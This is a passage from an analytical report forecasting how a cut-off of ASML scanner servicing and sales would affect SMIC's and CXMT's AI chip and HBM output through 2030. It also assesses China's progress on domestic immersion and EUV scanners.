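Huawei's 2026 output is about 0.88 million on this scale. If SMIC stopped making all other advanced chips, its output would fall below that level by 2030 only in the fast decline. But even the top row, which assumes no loss, is far below Epoch AI's scenario of 12 to 18 million for 2030. To reach that output, SMIC would need to add many more machines, and the MATCH Act would restrict their sale as well as their servicing. Unless the fleet declined quickly, the limits on sales would reduce China's 2030 AI chip output more than the loss of servicing would.

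These figures could be too low if SMIC has scanners in storage or can take some from other companies. In a fast decline, 30 scanners survive. If the government moved them all to 7 nm-class lines, they could print about 26,000 wafers a month, 5 to 15 times as many as SMIC's own surviving scanners. But moving an immersion scanner means taking it apart, transporting it and aligning it again, normally with ASML's help. The overhead track that SemiAnalysis describes at SMIC carries wafers between neighbouring fabs, so SMIC couldn't use it to send wafers to a scanner in CXMT's fab in another city.

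### Alignment, other machines and yield

A scanner can also keep running but align layers too poorly to make AI chips. The dozen critical layers in the American Enterprise Institute's account need the best alignment, or overlay, and take 24 to 48 exposures, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the total. A fab with 23 scanners would therefore need up to ten well-aligned ones to work at full speed. If drift left it with only five, its 7 nm-class output would halve, even though the other 18 were still printing wafers.

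But if the fab kept its best machines for the critical layers, a loss of accuracy in half the scanners might not reduce output at all.

Other machines could also hold production back. Each scanner is normally attached to a machine, usually made by Tokyo Electron, that coats wafers with resist before exposure and develops the resist afterwards. If that machine stops, the scanner has no coated wafers to expose. Fabs could replace some failed etching and deposition machines with Chinese ones, but they would have to qualify each replacement, and a new machine that behaves slightly differently can lower yields for months.

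Lower yield would cut output further than the loss of machines alone. Suppose the surviving scanners spend 20% less time printing and defects rise from 0.26 to 0.35 per square centimetre, an increase assumed here for illustration. The yield of the Ascend 950's 4 cm² die would fall from 35% to 25%, and each surviving scanner would provide 44% fewer working dies. Under the medium decline, SMIC would then make 0.6 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents a year at the end of 2030, instead of 1.1 to 3.3 million.

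### Putting AI chips first

The Chinese government could protect AI chip output by cutting production of other chips. SMIC could switch wafers from Huawei's phone processors to its AI dies without moving any machines, because both use the same 7 nm-class processes. By the earlier estimate, the phone processors use more than twice as many wafers as the Ascend 950s.

Patel and colleagues argue that China has no strategic reason to make those phone chips. Xiaomi and Oppo get their processors from TSMC in Taiwan, so Chinese shoppers could still buy phones. But Huawei would lose much of a profitable business, and SMIC earns more reliably from small phone chips than from large AI dies with poor yields. Both companies would probably need government pressure or compensation to give up phone chips.

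SMIC could sustain AI chip output for years by giving those chips priority. Suppose it starts with 20,000 wafers a month and reserves the 4,400 that Huawei's Ascend 950s need in 2026. Its capacity wouldn't fall below 4,400 until about September 2029 in the fast decline, or 2034 in the medium decline. If SMIC instead cut every product equally, AI chip output would start falling as soon as scanner capacity did.

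The reserve would run out sooner if Huawei were trying to grow. If SMIC had to supply the 8,000 wafers a month that Huawei needs for 2028, it would run short in autumn 2028 under the fast decline. Memory limits Huawei's output in most forecasts for that year, so logic dies would become the scarcer part at roughly that point. If SMIC started with 60,000 wafers a month, it would not run short until about the middle of 2030.

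Car chip production would fall less than phone or memory chip production, because most car chips are made with older processes that need few or no immersion exposures. Taking scanners from memory fabs would do more harm. CSIS reports that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and AI servers need ordinary memory as well as high-bandwidth memory.

### Memory for AI accelerators

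HBM already limits how many of the better accelerators Huawei can make, and a cut-off could reduce the supply further because the MATCH Act would also block servicing for the memory maker CXMT (CNAS, 2026). Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on the Entity List, but they don't say how many spare parts it bought.

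CXMT has more room than SMIC to protect AI, because HBM takes less than a tenth of its wafers. If its total capacity of about 350,000 wafers a month shrank at the three assumed rates from mid-2027, it would have the following wafers left:

| Decline | CXMT wafers per month, end of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 324,000 | 292,000 |
| Medium | 250,000 | 160,000 |
| Fast | 124,000 | 31,000 |

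Even after the fast decline, CXMT could in principle supply the 100,000 HBM wafers a month that Wang and colleagues forecast for the end of 2028, but only by giving up most of its ordinary memory production. By the end of 2030, its entire output would roughly equal its HBM production in 2026. The slow decline would leave plenty of wafers for HBM, though far fewer than the 490,000 a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for CXMT in 2030.

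CXMT may be more vulnerable to losing the machines that make holes in HBM dies than to losing scanners. To make HBM, a company must etch deep holes through each memory die, fill them with metal, thin the wafers and bond the dies into a stack. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT can still buy advanced machines for the holes from Japanese suppliers, so a Japanese withdrawal would hurt it directly. They think restrictions on bonding machines matter less because CXMT can use older models at a slower pace. Chinese packaging companies are also building capacity for these steps.

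CXMT also has to convert its standard production lines to HBM, and it hadn't yet installed the equipment to do so when Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025. A cut-off in mid-2027 would come in the middle of that expansion, when help from suppliers is most valuable, so it could slow the growth of HBM well before CXMT ran short of working scanners.

### Chinese immersion scanners

China could replace some of the lost capacity with its own scanners. Shanghai Aishengna plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a July Reuters report that draws on the technology news outlet The Information. Reuters' source said the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

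SMIC has been testing a version of the scanner since September 2025 and aims to use it on production lines from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. It reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm through multipatterning. Neither its speed nor how accurately it aligns layers is public. JP Morgan analysts, quoted by The Straits Times, cautioned that building a few scanners is very different from building ones that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers.

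ASML went through the same stage. The first wafers from its immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects each, many of them caused by bubbles in the water, according to Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine. ASML needed years to solve such problems, but its patents now describe many of the solutions, which should save Chinese engineers some time.

If Aishengna met its targets and then built 20 scanners a year, China would have 85 of them by the end of 2030. If each did half the work of an ASML machine, together they would replace about 42 ASML machines, or three-quarters of the scanners lost in the slow decline, 23% in the medium one and 14% in the fast one. Even if the new scanners weren't good enough for the critical layers, they could help with AI chips by printing coarse layers, which would free ASML's machines for fine ones.

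The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic about scanners for the critical layers. It expects 7 nm-capable Chinese machines to reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s, based on two estimates of how long the same progress took elsewhere. The first uses the history of the whole industry, which took 27 to 30 years to get from early deep-ultraviolet machines to 7 nm-class production in 2018. Adding 27 years to 2011 and 30 years to 2002, two possible starting dates for China, gives 2038 and 2032. The second compares China's 2025 prototype with ASML's 2007 machines. ASML and its customers needed another 8 to 11 years from that point, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China.

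*Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) uses 2038 as the date for the first viable 7 nm-capable scanner. That is the latest year in the AI Futures Project's range, so it is a poor central estimate. By contrast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic deep-ultraviolet machines by 2030.

The AI Futures Project's forecast came out in June, a month before the reports that production had begun. Five machines that still need testing wouldn't meet its standard of large-scale commercial use, but they make the early end of its range more believable. That standard may also be too strict for a country cut off from servicing, because SMIC might have nothing better than the kind of scanner that ASML's customers in 2009 could reject for being slow or breaking down too often.

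Reliance on foreign parts is a reason to doubt that China can make many scanners of its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the Chinese scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses come from dismantled ASML scanners, each new Chinese machine uses up an old one, so the supply of old scanners limits production. According to James, Chinese companies also have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners need, so a Chinese scanner would be of little use without Japanese resist.

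### Extreme-ultraviolet scanners

An extreme-ultraviolet scanner would let SMIC avoid much of its multipatterning, but China is very unlikely to have one in mass production by 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project involving Huawei had built a prototype. The machine produces some extreme-ultraviolet light but hasn't made working chips, and it contains parts from old ASML scanners. CNAS gives 2030 as the earliest date for a commercially viable version. The AI Futures Project's methods give dates between 2037 and 2044.

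News from October 2026 does little to change this outlook. Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A start-up, Langdao Silex, then showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. ASML's commercial scanners use hundreds of watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the system three to five years from mass production, which means between late 2029 and late 2031. A scanner also needs mirrors and wafer stages, which are extremely hard to make too. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also describes a large remaining gap.

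### Would a cut-off speed up Chinese scanners?

CSIS argues that tighter restrictions on deep-ultraviolet machines could accelerate China's efforts to build its own. Its best evidence is China's policy response so far. In December 2025 China began requiring fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Lithography has lagged behind, and Chinese machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. The government has given Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to import foreign scanners for their Chinese fabs.

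The main commercial obstacle to better Chinese scanners is that fabs prefer ASML's, and a cut-off would remove that obstacle. The AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese chip executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to use a domestic lithography machine in its fabs. Toolmakers need fabs to run real wafers on their machines, find faults and report them, as TSMC did for ASML. Chinese fabs would have a much stronger reason to do this for domestic toolmakers if their ASML machines were failing.

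But much of that pressure already exists. SMIC's advanced fabs can't freely buy ASML's best machines, and Huawei now pays lithography suppliers and helps get their scanners into fabs. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan, quoted by Stanciuc, describes Huawei's role as "project management" for thousands of vendors and customers. A cut-off would add urgency to an effort that already has money, political support and a coordinator.

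CNAS, by contrast, argues that repairs would take scarce lithography engineers away from work on new machines. The AI Futures Project offers some support for the view that people are the scarcest input. Seven industry experts surveyed in 2021 rated skilled staff as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, and sources in China's extreme-ultraviolet project said its prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. But some of the work doesn't need such people, and the extreme-ultraviolet project has about 100 recent graduates taking parts apart and copying them.

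A cut-off would give SMIC more reason to test Chinese scanners, but failing machines would also make those tests harder. When a wafer is defective, engineers must work out whether the new scanner or another machine caused the fault, which is easier when the rest of the fab is stable.

Before 2030, the diversion of engineers and the disruption in the fabs seem likely to cancel out much of the benefit of added urgency. A machine expected in the mid-2030s would have to arrive about five years early to affect AI chips in 2030, and a cut-off starting in mid-2027 would leave little time for that. Doubling Aishengna's assumed output to 40 scanners a year from 2028 would give China 145 by the end of 2030. At half the productivity of ASML's machines, these would replace about 72 of them, which is more than China would lose in the slow scenario but only 39% of the loss in the medium one.
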